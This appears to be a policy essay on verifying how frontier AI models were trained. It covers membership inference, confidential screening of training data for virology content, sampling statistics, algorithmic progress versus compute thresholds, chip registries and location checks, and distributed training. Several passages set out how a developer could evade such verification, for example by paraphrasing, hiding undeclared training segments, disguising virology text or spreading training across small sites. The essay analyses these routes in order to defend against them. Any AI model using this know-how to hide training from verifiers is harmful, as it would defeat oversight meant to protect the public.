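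*Excess Separability* points out that combining weak evidence from a large collection of texts works better than testing them one by one. A publisher might compare thousands of its articles with unpublished drafts. But Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unsound because other people quote and discuss published articles, so a model could do better on the articles than on the drafts after training only on the discussion.

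A developer can also deliberately weaken the evidence by paraphrasing texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on AI-generated paraphrases. Nine membership tests using the original texts became much less accurate, although the model had still learned the content. The paper also notes that the 2025 American copyright ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions rather than technical analysis of the model.

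Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text:

- **Random markers.** A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before releasing it, then tests how well the model predicts that number compared with the other 999,999,999. If the real number ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million.
- **Watermarks.** The owner adds a hidden random pattern to its data before release and later tests the model for a response to that pattern.
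- **Recited passages.** A model would be extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage that it had never trained on.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting four commercial systems to recite long, nearly word-for-word passages from copyrighted books. The keeper of a restricted virology archive could make use of such recitation by putting different random numbers in each licensed laboratory's copy. If a model trained on a leaked copy recited those numbers, they would identify the laboratory whose copy had leaked.

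None of these methods can prove that a developer left a text out. A model may learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, and a developer that finds the markers can delete them. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how easily membership inference identified it, so a negative result on one test is of little use in predicting the result of the other.

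### Screening declared data in confidence

A verifier can learn more by examining the declared corpus itself, which the developer could load into an isolated evaluation site where programs would search it. The site also has to hide the verifier's secrets from the developer. These may include a list of forbidden virology files, which could help someone build a weapon.

The simplest program compares the hash of each document with the hashes of banned files. In practice it never produces a false match, but changing a single comma in a document prevents a true one. Searching for shared phrases is more robust. To build their benchmark, Shi and colleagues indexed each OLMo 2 model's whole training corpus and searched it for sequences of 13 consecutive words or tokens. They rejected a text as an example of material outside the training data if a fifth or more of its sequences appeared in the corpus.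 A verifier could run the same search for banned files, which would find lightly edited copies but miss thorough paraphrases.

Baker and colleagues suggest further checks that don't require a list of banned files:

- **Word frequencies.** A program checks whether the mix of tokens is normal for the declared kind of data.
- **Origins.** The developer shows where a random sample came from, for instance by giving its position in a public dataset or naming the company that supplied it.
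- **Predictability.** An existing model measures how easily it can predict the text. Text in a secret code should stand out as unusually difficult.
- **Reading by an AI model.** A capable model looks for forbidden subjects or signs of disguise.

Each check can fail. Legitimate data, such as text in rare languages or new kinds of scientific data, may look suspicious. Someone could plant a hidden message on a website, knowing that a public dataset would later include it. Accepting only old datasets would make this harder, but it would also keep honest developers from using recent text.

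The verifier also has to check the training code, because data can contain more than text. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train but actually copies finished weights hidden in its training data. They propose requiring separate parts of the code to measure the error, calculate the gradient and update the weights. The verifier could then replace the gradient calculation with its own and check that the results agree.

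In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid loading the data into a shared site. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such a proof normally reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a hospital approves a dataset, and the model's operator proves that the model's answers come from a model trained on that dataset. The paper implements this only for fine-tuning. A hospital's patients might value such a proof, but verifying a treaty would also require evidence of what else the model was trained on.

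### Working through a limit on virology text

Suppose a rule lets a developer train on at most 3 billion tokens of virology text. The example model from earlier sections trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the limit is 0.01 per cent of its data.

The developer divides the training sequence into 30 billion passages of 1,000 tokens and hashes each one, which produces about 1 TB of hashes. It combines these in a tree, as in the search for a disputed training step, and gives the verifier only the final 32-byte hash before training starts. This hash commits the developer to the sequence. To prove later that a passage belongs to it, the developer needs about 35 hashes from the tree, or roughly 1 KB. The commitment should cover the sequence the model trains on, because a commitment to the files alone wouldn't reveal whether the developer had repeated one virology textbook a hundred times. The developer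 must also add a secret random number to each passage before hashing it, so that the verifier can't guess the passage's contents from the hash.

After the developer has committed to its training data, the verifier picks 200,000 passages at random. The site checks each passage against its hash and runs a classifier, a program trained to recognise virology text. The sample should contain about 20 virology passages if the developer is exactly at the limit and about 40 if it is at twice the limit. If the verifier treats more than 30 as a violation, it will catch a developer at twice the limit about 94 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse one at exactly the limit about 1 per cent of the time.

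If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless passage in a thousand, it will raise about 200 false alarms. A larger model at the site could check the flagged passages and leave only disputed ones for people to read. The site then reports whether the count exceeded 30. Even if people had to read all 220 or so flagged passages, they would see less than a hundred-millionth of the corpus.

A stricter limit requires a larger sample, although reading it remains cheap at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier:

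| Limit on virology text | Passages to sample | Cost of reading them | False alarms to sort out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens | 200,000 | $400 | 200 |
| 300 million tokens | 2 million | $4,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 million tokens | 20 million | $40,000 | 20,000 |

Sampling cannot enforce a complete ban, which would require reading the whole corpus.

These error rates assume that the classifier recognises all virology text. Paraphrasing should matter less here than in membership inference, because a classifier can respond to the subject as well as the wording. A developer could still evade it with translation, invented code words or disguised genetic sequences. If it recognised only a tenth of the disguised text, a developer could use ten times the limit and appear to comply. Heavy disguise probably also makes the text harder for the model to learn from, but nobody seems to have measured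 by how much.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as virology. A news report about influenza is less dangerous than a laboratory protocol, though both might contain the same words. If the developer can inspect the classifier beforehand, the developer can practise evading it. A secret classifier is safer for the verifier, and the developer can accept one if the site physically limits the output to a single yes-or-no answer.

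The larger weakness is that a developer could train on data it left out of the commitment. The example model processes three billion tokens in about 13 minutes of its 90-day run, so a developer could replace ordinary text with that much undeclared virology text inside a single 24-minute segment. Random re-runs would probably miss that segment. If the developer spread the same text over the whole run, exact re-execution of almost any segment would reveal it.

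A developer could also train the model on more data after the inspection. Adding 3 billion tokens would take about 100 chips for a week and cost about $50,000, which is far too small a run for compute accounting to detect reliably. The verifier could check that the model customers use has the same hash as the inspected one, but this would miss a secret copy. A verifier can therefore use confidential screening to enforce a limit on declared data fairly cheaply, but would still find it very hard to rule out small undeclared additions.

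### Synthetic data and other models' output

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which gives a dishonest developer another way to hide forbidden data. It could train one model on banned virology papers, ask that model to write a textbook, and train a second model on the textbook. The second model's training data would contain none of the banned papers, so a search for copied phrases would probably find nothing, though a classifier might still recognise the subject.

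Baker and colleagues suggest that developers show the origin of synthetic data by providing the program that generated it. For text from a language model, that means recording the model's exact weights, the prompt, the software and the random seed. The verifier can then regenerate a random sample and check that it matches the original.

A match shows that the declared model generated the text, but not what data that model was trained on. The verifier would also need a training record for that model, and for any model whose output it was trained on. Proof-of-learning has a similar rule, which traces a model back through its predecessors to a random initialization, but here one corpus may contain text from dozens of models. Many of them may belong to other companies, which can withdraw old versions or refuse to share the weights.

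Web pages are even harder to check because many contain unlabelled AI-written text. Requiring a full history for every sentence would exclude most of the recent internet. A more workable rule might require full records only for text the developer generated or bought, with screening for the rest.

### Data produced during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer cannot commit to all the data beforehand because every batch depends on the latest weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* allows data to arrive in instalments, each with its own seed and random order, but each instalment must be large, so this approach doesn't extend to RL.

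The developer could commit to each batch of attempts as it appears, as suggested earlier for re-execution, but this would cover only the attempts it kept. A dishonest developer might generate many attempts and keep only those that push the weights in a direction it wants. The verifier therefore needs random seeds fixed in advance and a declared rule for which attempts count. It can then regenerate a sample, including rejected attempts, and check that the developer followed the rule. Baker and colleagues also think checks on how the data was generated might make up for the missing random order, but they do not present a tested method.

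The model's attempts also teach it very little without their scores. Suppose a model proposes changes to a virus's genetic sequence and a simulation rewards those that would help the virus spread. The model could acquire a dangerous skill from short strings of letters, with hardly any text that a virology classifier would recognise. Counting tokens would not measure what the model learned, since most of the information comes from the simulation.

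The record must include the environment, meaning the tasks, the tools the model can use and the method of scoring its attempts. If a fixed program does the scoring, the verifier can inspect it and run it again. If another AI model does the scoring, the verifier also needs that model's weights and some account of its training. The verifier cannot repeat scores from people or laboratory experiments on demand, so it would have to rely on signed records from whoever produced them. The web pages and tool outputs stored with each attempt may contain customers' private files and would need the same protection as the corpus.

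A rule for RL would be easier to check if it covered tasks and scoring programs instead of the text the model writes. Developers usually have a model try each task several times, so there are fewer tasks to examine than attempts, and far fewer scoring programs. Most of the tasks and scoring programs exist before training starts, so the developer can commit to them and the verifier can screen them at the isolated site. If the developer generates more tasks during the run, it would need to commit to them as they appear, and also to the program that generates them.

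## Whether falling costs favour the inspector or the hidden run

A developer could secretly train a model on another 3 billion tokens with about 100 chips in a week, but building a powerful model from scratch takes thousands of chips for months. Most verification designs rely on the difficulty of buying, powering and housing thousands of chips without anyone noticing. Falling prices make it cheaper to check a run of a given size. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so a secret run needs fewer chips each year and becomes harder to find.

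### The same model three years later

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, roughly what an H100 does at 40 per cent utilisation. In 90 days it does 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law applies, therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third every year, then after three years the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,200 of the same chips could do that in 90 days.

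The table compares this with the verifier's savings. Its figures are based on Beam's cost per FLOP and the assumption that the price of computing keeps halving every 21 months. The last row applies Shavit's formula for random inspections to a stock of ten million chips, on the assumption that every chip in the secret run holds an incriminating snapshot.

| | Now | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | $3 million | $0.9 million |
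| Training a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model | $300 million | $3.4 million |
| Chips needed to train it in 90 days | 32,000 | 1,200 |
| Chip inspections for a 90 per cent chance of finding the run | 720 | 19,000 |

Cheaper hardware helps both sides equally, but the developer also benefits from better algorithms. The verifier can easily check the smaller run if it knows about it, since repeating 1 per cent of the run costs only about $34,000, but finding the run is difficult.

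Today's 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 24 times the roughly 120,000 chip-days at which Baker and colleagues would count a run as large. In three years, the equivalent run would take 107,000 chip-days, just below that threshold. Compute accounting has the same problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a utilisation error of five percentage points leaves room for 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work. That is slightly too little for the run today, but in three years it would be enough for more than 20 equivalent runs.

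### How fast algorithms improve

Threefold a year is a convenient middle figure, but published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate that best fits Tadepalli's purpose concerns the computation needed to run a model, not to train it, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to training.

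Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

k is how much a model gains from extra computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that factor is about six. The estimate rises to nine when only the models with the best algorithms at each date are included.

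| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Chips needed after three years, starting from 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 4,000 to 150 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) | 2,000 (9,100 to 75) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) | 150 (32,000 to less than one) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times (3 to 40) | 44 (1,200 to less than one) |

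The extremes are hard to believe. One would mean no progress at all, and another would mean that a single chip could soon match a cluster of 32,000. They arise mainly because k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure it in only three families of models, all from Meta. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

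A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. But for very small models, trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper finds that the ten-year gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. It attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Progress that depends on a few large changes could slow for years and then jump with little warning to regulators.

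These figures also assume that the secret project has the best current methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods private, so a project without them would need more chips than the table shows.

Better algorithms help the verifier in one respect, by making records cheaper to interpret. Tadepalli's preferred estimate is that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, even without better hardware. At that rate, having a large AI model read the example training corpus would cost $1.8 million in three years instead of $60 million. The cost of interpreting records could therefore fall faster than the cost of storing them, but the verifier can only read the records of runs it knows about.

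Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the data are too poor. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model. Scher and colleagues propose that a treaty restrict research to slow this progress. In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If that holds, freezing the number of researchers would slow the decline in chips needed but not stop it.

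### The most capable models keep growing

The usual reply is that the largest runs keep growing too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation they use has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Three more years at that rate would bring them to about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of that size would need about four million of today's chips for 90 days. Even with much faster chips, it would be an enormous industrial project that nobody could keep secret.

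*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives every developer better performance for the same money. The largest investor therefore reaches a new capability first and has moved well ahead by the time a smaller developer reaches it.

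Monitoring large clusters thus covers a new capability for a limited time. If it takes 32,000 chips today and the verifier can reliably detect runs of 2,000 chips, the cover lasts until the number needed has fallen 16-fold:

years of cover = log(16) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The delay is four years if algorithms become twice as efficient each year, two and a half years if they become three times as efficient, and about a year and a half if they become six times as efficient. Faster chips shorten all three periods. A government could use this time to study what the most advanced models make possible and prepare defences before many others have the same ability.

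Whether monitoring the largest runs is enough depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the worry is a military advantage over rivals, the most capable model matters most, and monitoring the largest runs stays useful as long as extra computation gives a real lead. But if the worry is that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that model remains dangerous even when better ones exist. The better models may improve some defences, but more people still gain access to the older capability.

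The reply is weaker for a treaty that caps training. If honest developers have to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, their runs stop growing, while better algorithms let a secret run of fixed size produce increasingly capable models. Honest developers can use the same algorithms, but a cheat no longer has to keep up with competitors whose runs grow fivefold every year, so a secret run above the cap could produce the most capable model in the world.

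### What a threshold must do to keep up

A threshold meant to catch a particular capability has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. A threshold meant to catch only the largest runs has to rise fivefold a year, and would reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ over the same period. That is about 3,400 times the capability threshold, so a law has to make clear which purpose its threshold serves. A treaty meant to do both probably needs two thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower one.

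Legislators cannot safely set a schedule in advance for lowering the compute threshold. If efficiency improves two to six times a year, the right replacement for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could be anywhere from 1.25 × 10²⁵ down to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. It would be better to regularly test models trained just below the threshold, and lower the threshold when those models show the capability in question. Testers would need access to the models, so developers would have to report some runs that the main rules do not cover.

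Another option is to set the threshold low from the start. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares existing and proposed thresholds. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring it from 10²² FLOP upwards. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need less than 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years.

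Gaining this extra time means monitoring many more developers. At Beam's rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $3 million and one of 10²² about $30,000, which many university departments could afford. A lower threshold also gets closer to the ordinary computing that most supporters of monitoring want to leave alone. A compute threshold can therefore gain several years, but no fixed threshold will work indefinitely.

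### Finding chips that nobody declared

Rahman considers it impossible to hide a frontier-scale data centre, because its power use and size show up in grid data and satellite pictures. Smaller runs are harder to detect this way. Assuming each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts, while 1,200 need about 1.7. Many factories and hospitals use as much power as the smaller run.

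For smaller sites, the verifier needs a registry that tracks chips from the factory, like Shavit's directory of owners. The registry would have to be very accurate, because if the world has ten million chips, 1,200 is only 0.012 per cent of the total. It would need good evidence of what happened to every chip that an owner reported as broken or scrapped, and it would have to trace chips sold before it began.

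Current records are far from that standard, as the smuggling of American chips to China shows. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, puts the number at tens of thousands of chips a year. Other estimates are in dollars and mostly concern single cases:

- American prosecutors allege that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).
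- The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, moved nearly $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to La Nación's *Nvidia rastreará la ubicación de sus chips en el extranjero*. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company has counted every one of its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.
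- Reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to the office of an American senator quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

At $40,000 a chip, $510 million would buy about 13,000 chips and $12 billion about 300,000. The true numbers would be lower because those sums also cover the rest of the server. Even so, the smaller case would involve several times the 1,200 chips the example run may need in three years.

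These figures measure chips that escaped American export controls, not chips hidden from a treaty. China could declare smuggled chips if it joined an agreement, and many are probably running in ordinary commercial data centres. The estimates also leave out chips made in China, which American export records never covered. They do show how easily chips go untracked under today's paperwork. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports, for example, that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia.

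The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on chips, has very limited resources for tracking them through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Paying informants may help. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information and require the agency to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. The House of Representatives still had to vote on it.

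### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

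If a chip's reply to a server takes one millisecond, the chip must be within 100 km of that server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as the key has stayed in the chip. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The method needs no satellite receiver or new hardware if the chip can already sign messages. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated it on H100s.

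Location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites second-hand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for these checks, describes a 50-mile radius. Either distance is small enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but too large to distinguish two neighbouring data centres. The checks also don't show who is using the chip. Tech Times, which Voltgrid News cites, reported that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

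Under a treaty, location checks would mainly show which chips have stopped responding. A verifier would then have to find out whether each one was broken, disconnected or somewhere it should not be. If thousands of chips at one company stopped responding, that would be an obvious reason for a visit. A few hundred spread across many owners might look like normal failures, so the registry also needs proof that scrapped chips have been destroyed.

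### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location tool

The United States may soon require such checks on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and a House committee passed it in 2026 with overwhelming support, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq. It could become law as part of the annual defence act, which Eastland notes Congress has passed every year for half a century.

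*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the committee passed in March. That version gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited country. The mechanism can be software, hardware or periodic visits, so the department could choose audits over signal-delay checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, because an inspection the owner expects is much weaker evidence. The requirement would also cover only exported chips, whereas a treaty would have to account for those in American data centres too.

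Nvidia already has a tool that could meet part of the requirement. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built optional software to indicate which country a chip was in. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on the customer's server sends data such as power use and temperature to Nvidia's cloud service. It works with three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can cryptographically prove their identity. The H100 belongs to the oldest of the three, so the verifier would have to trust its owner more.

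Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that it will continue to check chips at customers' sites, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That would be about 1 per cent of the ten million chips assumed above. The true share is unknown because, as Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia has not published the total number of its chips in use, and no outsider has checked the 100,000 figure. Nvidia has not said when foreign cloud companies must start using the service. Before Nvidia announced that requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

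Checking where chips are also doesn't show who is renting them. A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. New American rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, but checking compliance requires finding out who a cloud company's customers are and what they run.

### Training spread over many small sites

Registries and power data work best if a large run has to take place in a few large clusters. Rahman tested whether this is still true by simulating training spread over many small sites with slow connections, and found that a well-resourced developer could exceed existing and proposed limits on training without using any site large enough to need registration under current proposals. Spreading the work wastes more computation as the number of sites grows, which makes the largest runs far more expensive. Rahman therefore sees the practice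 as a serious problem for compute limits but expects it to be least attractive at the frontier.

No one has carried out such a run at the largest scales in the study. Rahman extrapolated from published experiments, and the most recent experiment used to check Rahman's model trained a network with 72 billion parameters. Rahman thinks most of the assumptions are unfavourable to the cheat and that new methods may make distributed training more efficient. The study also concentrates on pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication.

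Detection is harder too. Even after finding one small site, a regulator might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run. Traffic between sites could still be a clue, since low-communication training was clearly distinguishable from inference in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small test.

Rahman proposes that governments register clusters by their chips' memory as well as their computing speed. Scher and colleagues would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. But a limit on speed alone can miss older or slower chips with a lot of memory, which determines how large a model a site can hold. If governments set limits on both, more of the useful sites would have to register, and sites below the limits would be less efficient for training large models. Rahman would also use chip tracking, whistleblower protection and forensic accounting to find suspicious purchases and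 payments, none of which depend on the size of any one site.

Registration limits will also need to fall. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then about seven years from now 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. At sixfold a year, they could do so about four years from now. Nobody can confidently extend the trend that far, and 16 chips may not have enough memory for the model. But if the trend did continue, even the strictest registration rule now proposed would exempt a machine capable of matching that run.
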